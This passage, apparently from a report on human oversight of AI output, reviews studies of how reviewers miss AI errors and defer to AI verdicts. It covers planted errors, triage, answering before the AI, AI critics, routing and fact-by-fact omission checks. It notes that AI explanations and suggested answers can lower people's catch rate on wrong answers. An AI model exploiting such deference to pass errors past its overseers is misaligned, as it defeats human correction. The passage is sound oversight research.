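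| Judgement | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected probability | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person's estimates separately made misses more common. Each person had seen few items with known answers, and Epping and colleagues warn that individual corrections can overshoot when targets are rare. The pooled probabilities were consistently too low. About three-quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% showed blasts, and the group correction moved many of these above 50%. The correction in effect changed the group's criterion after everyone had finished, without asking anyone to be more suspicious.

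The same method could work for drafts if reviewers estimated the probability that each draft contained an error, though few organisations could afford nine reviewers per draft. The method is more realistic for labelling data to train other models. Image classifiers trained on the pooled yes/no answers missed 24% of blasts, so they reproduced most of the labellers' misses.

Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of known items for feedback and for measurement. The feedback set can contain extra targets, while the measurement set should match the real base rate. The base rate in their study was 20%, much higher than the rate of serious errors in most AI output, so the gains may differ where errors are rarer.

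### Sorting outputs before review

Triage concentrates the natural errors instead of adding new ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs contain errors, and an automated screen flags 10% of the outputs, including 70% of those with errors. The table shows the flagged and unflagged outputs separately. The catch rates again assume that the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and uses the best criterion for when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

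| Pile | Outputs | Errors | Base rate | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 17% | 34 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 54% | 75 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 60 | 0.67% | 7% | 4 |

Sorting more than doubles the number of errors caught, from 34 to 79, while false alarms rise from about 16 to 26. But in the unflagged pile, the reviewer catches only four of the 60 errors, compared with about ten without sorting.

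Reviewers can catch even more errors by concentrating their time on flagged outputs. On Lijo's search curve, if errors take five minutes to find on average, reviewers who spend one minute on each of the 10,000 outputs catch 36 errors. If they instead spend ten minutes on each flagged output and none on the rest, they catch 121 in the same total time. They would catch fewer errors overall if they moved some of that time to the unflagged outputs, but if they leave those unread, they miss all 60 errors in them.

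These figures probably make review of the unflagged pile look better than it is, because the errors that get past a screen are likely to be the more plausible ones, with a lower d′. The screen may miss some kinds of error completely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted review of payments in a US food aid programme, and notes that perfect detection of some kinds of error does not help with the kinds the AI cannot detect. Combining the AI's flags with ordinary review of unflagged cases makes the result depend less on the AI. Checking a random sample of the unflagged pile would also show how much the screen misses, but in the example above a sample of 300 would contain only two errors on average.

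A screen that flags nearly everything does little to make errors less rare. *One note in three* (2026), an automated check of notes from three AI scribes, found that changing only the review standard raised the share of notes flagged from 28% to 97%. At 97%, the flagged notes are almost the whole collection, so errors are almost as rare among them as they were before screening.

The order of work may also matter. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that what people have just seen affects what they report next, so a reviewer might stay alert for a while after moving from the flagged pile to the other. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a run with many targets fades within a few dozen items. Alternating short batches from the two piles might therefore work better than finishing one pile first, though reviewers would lose some of their extra readiness to flag items in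 the flagged pile.

### Changing the question or the feedback

Another method changes the task rather than the base rate. In "similarity search", people pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not the target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested this in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. Under the usual instructions, people missed targets much more often when targets were rare, but the researchers did not detect this effect with similarity search.

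But people pick a sentence from every note, even when it contains no error. If 20 of 1,000 notes contained an error, at least 980 of the picks would be correct sentences, and someone would still have to decide which picks were real errors. Becker and colleagues report that when Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision as a second step, the effect of rarity came back.

A reviewer of AI output who is asked "Which sentence is most likely to be wrong?" could look up the chosen sentence in the source instead of judging it by eye, which might avoid the problem. The question would at least make the reviewer check one claim in every note. But if the error were perfectly plausible, the reviewer would be guessing, with a one in seven chance of choosing the sentence with the wrong blood-test date in the seven-sentence note from earlier. The question would not help with omissions, because there is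 no sentence to choose.

Researchers have also reduced misses by lying to people about their performance. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses. They then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a later mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual effect of rarity, making people too ready to report cancer.

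Schwark and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their misses and false alarms roughly equal in number. With 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and a d′ of 2, someone doing this would make about seven of each. If the feedback added 20 imaginary misses, the same person would miss about five real errors and raise about 25 false alarms to match the apparent total of 25 misses. On this account, the feedback would lead them to catch about two more errors and raise about 18 more false alarms.

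An organisation could hardly keep giving false feedback to professionals, who can check the cases themselves. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because a clinic could not hide them from radiologists. False feedback would also teach a doctor that a correct note was wrong. Planting errors avoids this because the feedback on them is true.

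## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

Planting errors and sorting outputs change how often reviewers see a mistake, but reviewers still usually read the AI's answer before forming their own view. To keep that answer from influencing their judgement, an organisation can delay showing it, show the evidence without the verdict, tell reviewers where the AI tends to fail, or add a second reviewer.

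### Answering before the AI

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they accept advice on it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists early forms such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

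Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants chose which ingredient to remove so as to cut the most carbohydrates, and picked a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

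In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the three forcing versions, one made people answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
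|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

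Forcing also brought no significant gain across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. If we count any departure from the suggestion as a flag, forcing raises d′ from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the criterion. It seems to have made people slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but also more willing to reject both.

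People rated the forcing versions more complex, at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared at once. The more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its review software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the version that lets the most errors through.

The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of those who enjoy it who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant, but both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

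People may also give up a right answer after committing to it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants before a robot responded. Their first answers were mostly right and the robot's responses were random, yet people changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed.

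### The heart-sound trial

A randomised trial found no overall benefit from having physicians answer before seeing an AI's verdict. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the verdict.

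The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

The physicians' final answers were 81% accurate in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had answered before seeing the AI's verdict ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, the last block's figures are also the share of AI errors that physicians caught.

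The gap is too uncertain to show that answering first does harm, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The result does make a large benefit from answering first unlikely in that block.

The trial has other limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and no participant could examine a patient or consult other clinical information. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, so the effects of its decline could be mixed up with those of practice or fatigue. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret. The decline was much steeper than many real faults would cause, yet only six participants mentioned it without prompting, and only 18 reported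 it when asked directly about changes in the system.

Forming an independent view helps little if the reviewer cannot judge the case. A doctor who could only guess whether a heart sound was abnormal would disagree with the AI about half the time, however accurate it was, so disagreement would not be evidence of an error. But inability to judge does not explain the results of this trial. The physicians' first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers given after seeing the AI's verdict. The physicians could judge many of the recordings but then deferred to the AI.

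Giving way is reasonable for someone who believes the advertised accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.30) / (0.96 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.70) = 91%

If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same calculation gives 30%, and the doctor should usually keep their own answer. Answering first preserves the doctor's judgement, but the doctor still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the AI's. If they rely on the 96% figure after the system has broken down, they will give the AI too much weight.

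The physicians seem to have doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because they had not planned the analysis to test it.

Recording people's first answers could still help, because how often they disagree with the AI can reveal a fault. The doctor in the example would disagree on about 32% of cases when the AI was 96% accurate, 50% when it was 50% accurate, and 70% when it was always wrong. One doctor could easily miss this change over ten recordings, but a hospital comparing hundreds of answers would not. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

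### Evidence without a verdict

A designer can leave out the AI's conclusion, rather than delay it, and show only what the AI found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of people recruited online saw different parts of the fact-checker's work and judged whether the sentences were accurate.

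The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60% of them, while unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3%, a small but significant gain.

When the AI fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, so the quotations did no detectable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than unaided people. Search results without selected quotations made little difference in either case.

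A reader can judge a quotation without trusting the AI's conclusion. An AI scribe could likewise show the transcript passage behind each sentence of a note. The doctor would see, beside "Blood test in one week", an instruction to have the test one week before the next visit. But the AI would still choose which passage to show, and it would show none for the weight loss that the note left out.

The advantage disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation would therefore need to retest such an aid as its reviewers improved.

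Offering two possible answers instead of one verdict may not solve the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5.3 points and not significant. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A reviewer of the clinical note could similarly answer "When is the blood test due?" from the recording, and software could compare that answer with the draft.

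### Telling reviewers where the AI fails

If reviewers knew which answers to doubt, they could save their own judgement for those cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone, and four other groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of the four saw only the predictions, while the other three each also saw one of the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

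The researchers produced that last figure by training a simpler model to predict where the AI would go wrong. The model sorted people into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside its overall accuracy.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same team, reports that showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them its accuracy on similar past cases did. The article calls the latter a localised reliability signal. Signal detection theory suggests why it might work better. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can change how readily people reject the AI's answers but cannot help them choose which ones to reject. A figure that varies from case to case can help them choose, and so can raise d′.

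The evidence is less consistent than the later article suggests. Behzad and colleagues had concluded that any information about the AI's performance improved results, which conflicts with the finding about overall accuracy. The later article also reports that the local figure was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. This is puzzling because the researchers chose cases in which the confidence score and the local figure were either both above 80% or both below it. So when the AI was confidently wrong, the local figure was also misleadingly high.

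The participants were also members of the public, although the later article draws lessons for physicians, and they were told after every answer whether they were right. Doctors seldom get feedback that quickly, and a hospital would need many verified past cases to calculate a local figure.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is much easier to provide but gives reviewers no idea where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested them.

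Individual experiments on warnings disagree. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), secondary school students solved mathematical puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) found that a warning about hallucination made 208 Korean adults less likely to accept false statements by AI. But the warning may have changed only their criterion, making them doubt true statements just as much.

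In a study described by Scientific American, researchers at Boston University tried more specific warnings. They told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. Students seldom checked the mathematics problems, and the warning had no significant effect on this.

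Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematics, and some said the time limit had made them check less often. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that competing pressures and existing trust had overridden the warning. A specific warning therefore needs to be believable, and reviewers need enough time to act on it.

An interface can also let users check an answer, or require them to. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 people, a chatbot gave false information, and some participants were allowed or required to verify it. Those who verified it found it less credible. The experiment measured reactions to misinformation, so it does not show whether the same procedure would also lower people's trust in true answers.

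### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose two people each miss 40% of errors, and an organisation holds back any output that either of them flags. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get through.

Reviewers often find the same errors difficult, however. If each has a miss rate of m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

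P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

To derive this, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score has mean m and variance m(1 − m). The covariance between the two scores is P(both miss) − m², and dividing it by the variance gives ρ. With m at 40% and ρ at 0.4, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 26%, of errors.

The table extends the example, with each reviewer also raising false alarms on 10% of correct outputs and the same correlation applying to those.

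| Correlation ρ | Both miss the error | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | At least one false alarm on a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 36% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 10% |

Reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose half the errors are conspicuous and half are plausible, and each reviewer misses 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, or 40% overall. If two reviewers work separately, 1% of the conspicuous errors and 49% of the plausible ones get past both. That is 25% of all errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.38 between their misses. The second reviewer catches 90% of the conspicuous errors that the first missed, but only 30% of the plausible ones.

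The fact-checking data from Jain and colleagues suggest that people do share many mistakes. Individuals were 75.1% accurate on the full set of sentences, and the majority verdict of about five or six people per sentence was 80.6% accurate. If each person had an independent 75% chance of being right about every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. (Majority voting can also increase misses when most reviewers miss an error, as it did with rare cancer cells.)

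Breast screening provides evidence from practice because many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, pooled studies comparing double reading with single reading. When the programme had a procedure for settling disagreements, double reading found somewhat more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would tend to increase recalls, so the procedure matters as well as the extra reader.

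People may check less carefully if they know that another person or a machine is also checking, which is a form of social loafing. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on the task. The partner was a machine with a good record, so the effect of a human colleague could be larger or smaller.

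Two reviewers would still catch more errors than one if each loafed a little. Suppose the correlation between their misses is 0.4, and each reviewer's miss rate rises from 40% alone to 50% in a pair. Together they would miss 35% of errors. If each missed about 55%, the pair would do no better than one reviewer working alone.

The second reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the first one's, because people anchor on colleagues as well as machines, as the Greek teachers did. Two reviewers who both start from the AI's answer may also defer to it on the same cases, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors even if neither knows what the other decided.

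An organisation also has to decide whether to add a second reviewer or give the first one more time. Lijo's search curve assumes that anyone who reaches an error will recognise it. On that curve, two independent people who spend five minutes each together miss the same share of errors as one person who spends ten, so the second person adds nothing. But a doctor who does not know that a patient takes a certain drug could reread a dangerous prescription for an hour without seeing the problem, while a pharmacist with the patient's drug record might spot it at once.

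## Using AI to help people find errors

An AI assistant might catch errors that a doctor misses in a consultation note, since it can read the whole transcript in seconds and doesn't get tired. It can suggest possible errors, find evidence for or against a doubtful sentence, or break the review into smaller questions.

But the assistant also makes mistakes, and they are as well written as the errors it is supposed to expose. It may object to a correct sentence or defend a wrong one. Its benefit to reviewers therefore depends on whether it raises their sensitivity (d′) or only changes their criterion for flagging an output.

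### Explanations and early critics

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Without help, people judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those who read passages from Wikipedia reached 73%, and those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation reached 74% in less than half the time.

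ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. When it was wrong, people who had read its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. If we count disagreement with ChatGPT as flagging an error, the published averages give these values of d′ and the criterion.

| Help | Catch rate (ChatGPT wrong) | False alarm rate (ChatGPT right) | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
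| None | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Every kind of help raised sensitivity (d′), probably because ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same Wikipedia passages. Explanations that gave a single verdict also made people much more reluctant to disagree. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in d′ are unreliable. The most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. Such errors are easy to notice, and newer models probably make fewer of them.

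An AI critic looks for faults in an answer instead of defending it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out faults in code. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did.

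When reviewers started from the AI critic's comments, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than reviews by people working alone. The reviewers often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. They were useful as a filter, but the critic's comments largely determined what they looked at.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critic's list of problems. Longer lists caught more bugs but contained more false claims, much as a lower criterion produces more hits and more false alarms. Reviewers working with the critic achieved a better trade-off than the critic alone, which suggests that they added sensitivity rather than just shifting the criterion.

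The critic also examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was probably good at choosing which answers to recheck, but some raters may also have believed criticisms that were wrong.

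Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI criticisms helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. They also note that most studies of AI-assisted oversight check whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real fault. A doctor who rejects the blood-pressure note because of an imagined dosing error has reached the right verdict, but may change a dose that was already correct and leave the wrong date for the blood test.

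### Long lists of possible faults

Newer AI critics still miss many planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into research papers from eight subject areas. The best system caught 71.6% of them. It divided each paper into passages and compared each passage with its neighbours and a running summary of the paper so far. The same model caught 59.8% when it read the whole paper at once, so dividing the work seems to have helped.

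Combining different models helped further. The six models in that study together caught 83.3% of the errors. In Litvak's set of 100 errors, the best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more, so the gain came from differences between the systems rather than extra attempts.

Someone then has to read all the comments. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the comments that did not match a planted error may describe real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. Nguyen and colleagues also offered their system to the public and collected votes on its comments. Users gave 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained mostly about false or trivial criticisms.

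*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured how often AI reviewers make false criticisms by running them on papers without planted errors. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10% of the criticisms clearly false. But when the leading systems criticized mathematics, 30% of the criticisms were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms. A reader can't trust all of a critic's comments equally, and the mathematical ones may take the most work to check.

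Software can also help with that checking. *PremiseCheck* (2026) splits each review comment on a paper into the factual claims it depends on, then compares each claim with the paper. In the reviews used to test it, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. In a simulation, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper uncovered a mistaken comment for 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% when a model judged each comment as a whole. The method also identifies which claim looks false, so a person knows what to look up.

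### Errors that people could correct

An AI assistant and a human reviewer can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, covering 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks, such as answering factual questions, deciding whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

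The researchers define the opportunity as the share of items that the committee gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the AI gets right and the committee gets wrong. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

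Someone who always knew which source to trust would be right whenever either source was, or 78.0% of the time. That figure equals Sonnet's accuracy plus the opportunity, and also the committee's accuracy plus the risk. The largest possible gain over the better source is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 12.7 points.

People complemented Sonnet better than another AI did. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with models' errors, while Sonnet's had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Among robot tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. In one set of messages about insider trading, Sonnet mistook 31 honest messages for deceptive ones when people had judged them correctly, and people made the opposite mistake on two.

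These figures don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that both people and models found difficult. They excluded several other sets of tasks because models already got nearly everything right on them.

### How assistance reduced those corrections

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each, and the person saw them in random order without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also change Gemini's answers.

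Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But with help, people were much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. The table compares each kind of help with the normal answers of the model that supplied it. The catch rate is the committee's accuracy when the model was wrong, and the false alarm rate is the committee's error rate when the model was right.

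| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's errors, no help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet's errors, suggested answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Gemini's errors, no help | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Gemini's errors, smaller questions | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 | 1.01 |

The last three columns are approximate values calculated from the published results. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so a committee could reject the model's answer and still be wrong, which counts as a miss here. With that caveat, both kinds of help raised the criterion, meaning that people agreed with the model more often. The suggested answers also seem to have lowered sensitivity, while the smaller questions left it about the same, so neither made people better at seeing where the model was wrong.

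That can be dangerous even when average accuracy rises. For detailed robot plans that were unsafe, committees' accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. With help, they became more accurate on the safe plans. A factory or hospital might accept a few more unnecessary refusals to avoid approving the extra unsafe plans.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the choice of model could explain some of the difference in results.

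Differences in access to information could also account for part of the overall result. The assistants could not search the web, but the models used for comparison could on two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, committees that saw suggested answers were 26.3 points less accurate than unaided committees, some of which may have searched the web. But the fall in correct answers where the model was wrong is large, appears with both kinds of help, and matches what Si and colleagues found with explanations.

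Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% when choosing the better of two replies. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they may have chosen the wrong one because the reasons for it were more persuasive.

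The smaller questions often left people little to do. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were supposed to supply knowledge the model lacked, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

In one example, people chose between two replies to a question about music and hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The three unaided people preferred it, as the original user had. For three other people, Gemini posed a smaller question, whether that reply contained an irrelevant reference, and answered "yes". All three chose the other reply. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the remark about the film. By asking about irrelevance, Gemini had presented its mistaken assumption as a reason to reject the reply.

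### Choosing whose answer to use

Routing software sends each item either to a person or to the AI, instead of showing people the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues used routing to improve fact-checking. Their AI fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. When people decided the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving those people the AI's evidence without its verdict raised combined accuracy to 91.3%.

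Routing succeeded there because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. Shi and colleagues could not reproduce this across their wider range of tasks. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, with several routing rules for each. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

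Some routers brought small gains. Across all test items, the best routing between Sonnet and unaided people was 0.9 points more accurate than Sonnet alone, while perfect routing would have gained about 12 points.

The routers had trouble with errors the AI made confidently. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times it was asked, so a router that compared Sonnet's consistency with the committee's kept Sonnet's answer even though the committee was right. Routing by the content of the question did not solve this. Three routers, one based on consistency and two on content, all missed the same 59% (approximately) of possible human corrections in the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, compared with 3–4% in the other tasks.

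Routing by confidence therefore has the same weakness as triage, because reviewers may never see the errors that most need a person. A better-calibrated score does not necessarily help, since routing depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Rescaling a model's confidence can make answers scored at 80% confidence correct 80% of the time without improving that ranking.

### Checking for omissions one fact at a time

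Smaller questions can work much better when the checker can look up each answer. Fox and colleagues tested this on AI models that check clinical notes for omissions. They started with notes that included every item on a list of important facts from the consultation's transcript, then made 293 versions with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

An AI checker scored each altered note and its original separately. Across eight designs, the checkers gave the altered note the worse score 79–94% of the time when it contained something false, and 50–63% of the time when it omitted something. Ties counted as half, and guessing would achieve 50%. When asked "Is anything missing?", the checker has no text to compare with the transcript.

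Fox and colleagues changed the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked. The first three rows of the table show some results for notes checked one at a time, as they would be in practice. The last two rows show methods that list the facts first. d′ and c are again calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ | Criterion c |
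|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the note's contents are supported | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| Also asks whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Same questions, averages eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| Lists facts and checks each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Lists and checks facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 | 0.94 |

Asking about missing information made the checker flag four times as many notes with omissions, but also almost four times as many complete notes. Nearly all of this was a change in criterion, meaning that the checker became more willing to flag any note. Listing the facts improved sensitivity, raising d′ to about 1.2, but the checker still missed most of the omissions. These estimates are rough because there were only 112 complete notes, of which the two methods flagged three and seven.

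For the blood-pressure visit, where the scribe left out the patient's lost weight, checking each fact separately would work like this:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the important facts. One is that the patient has lost six kilos without trying. In one test, the lists averaged 39 facts.
2. A second model removes duplicates and anything the transcript does not support. It grades the remaining facts as critical, supporting or peripheral.
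3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software checks again for each fact that seems to be absent.
5. If a critical fact is still absent, the software flags the note and names the fact.

The third step replaces a search for something missing with a series of searches for specific facts. In another test, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary checker the list of facts but still asked for a single overall score. This produced only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

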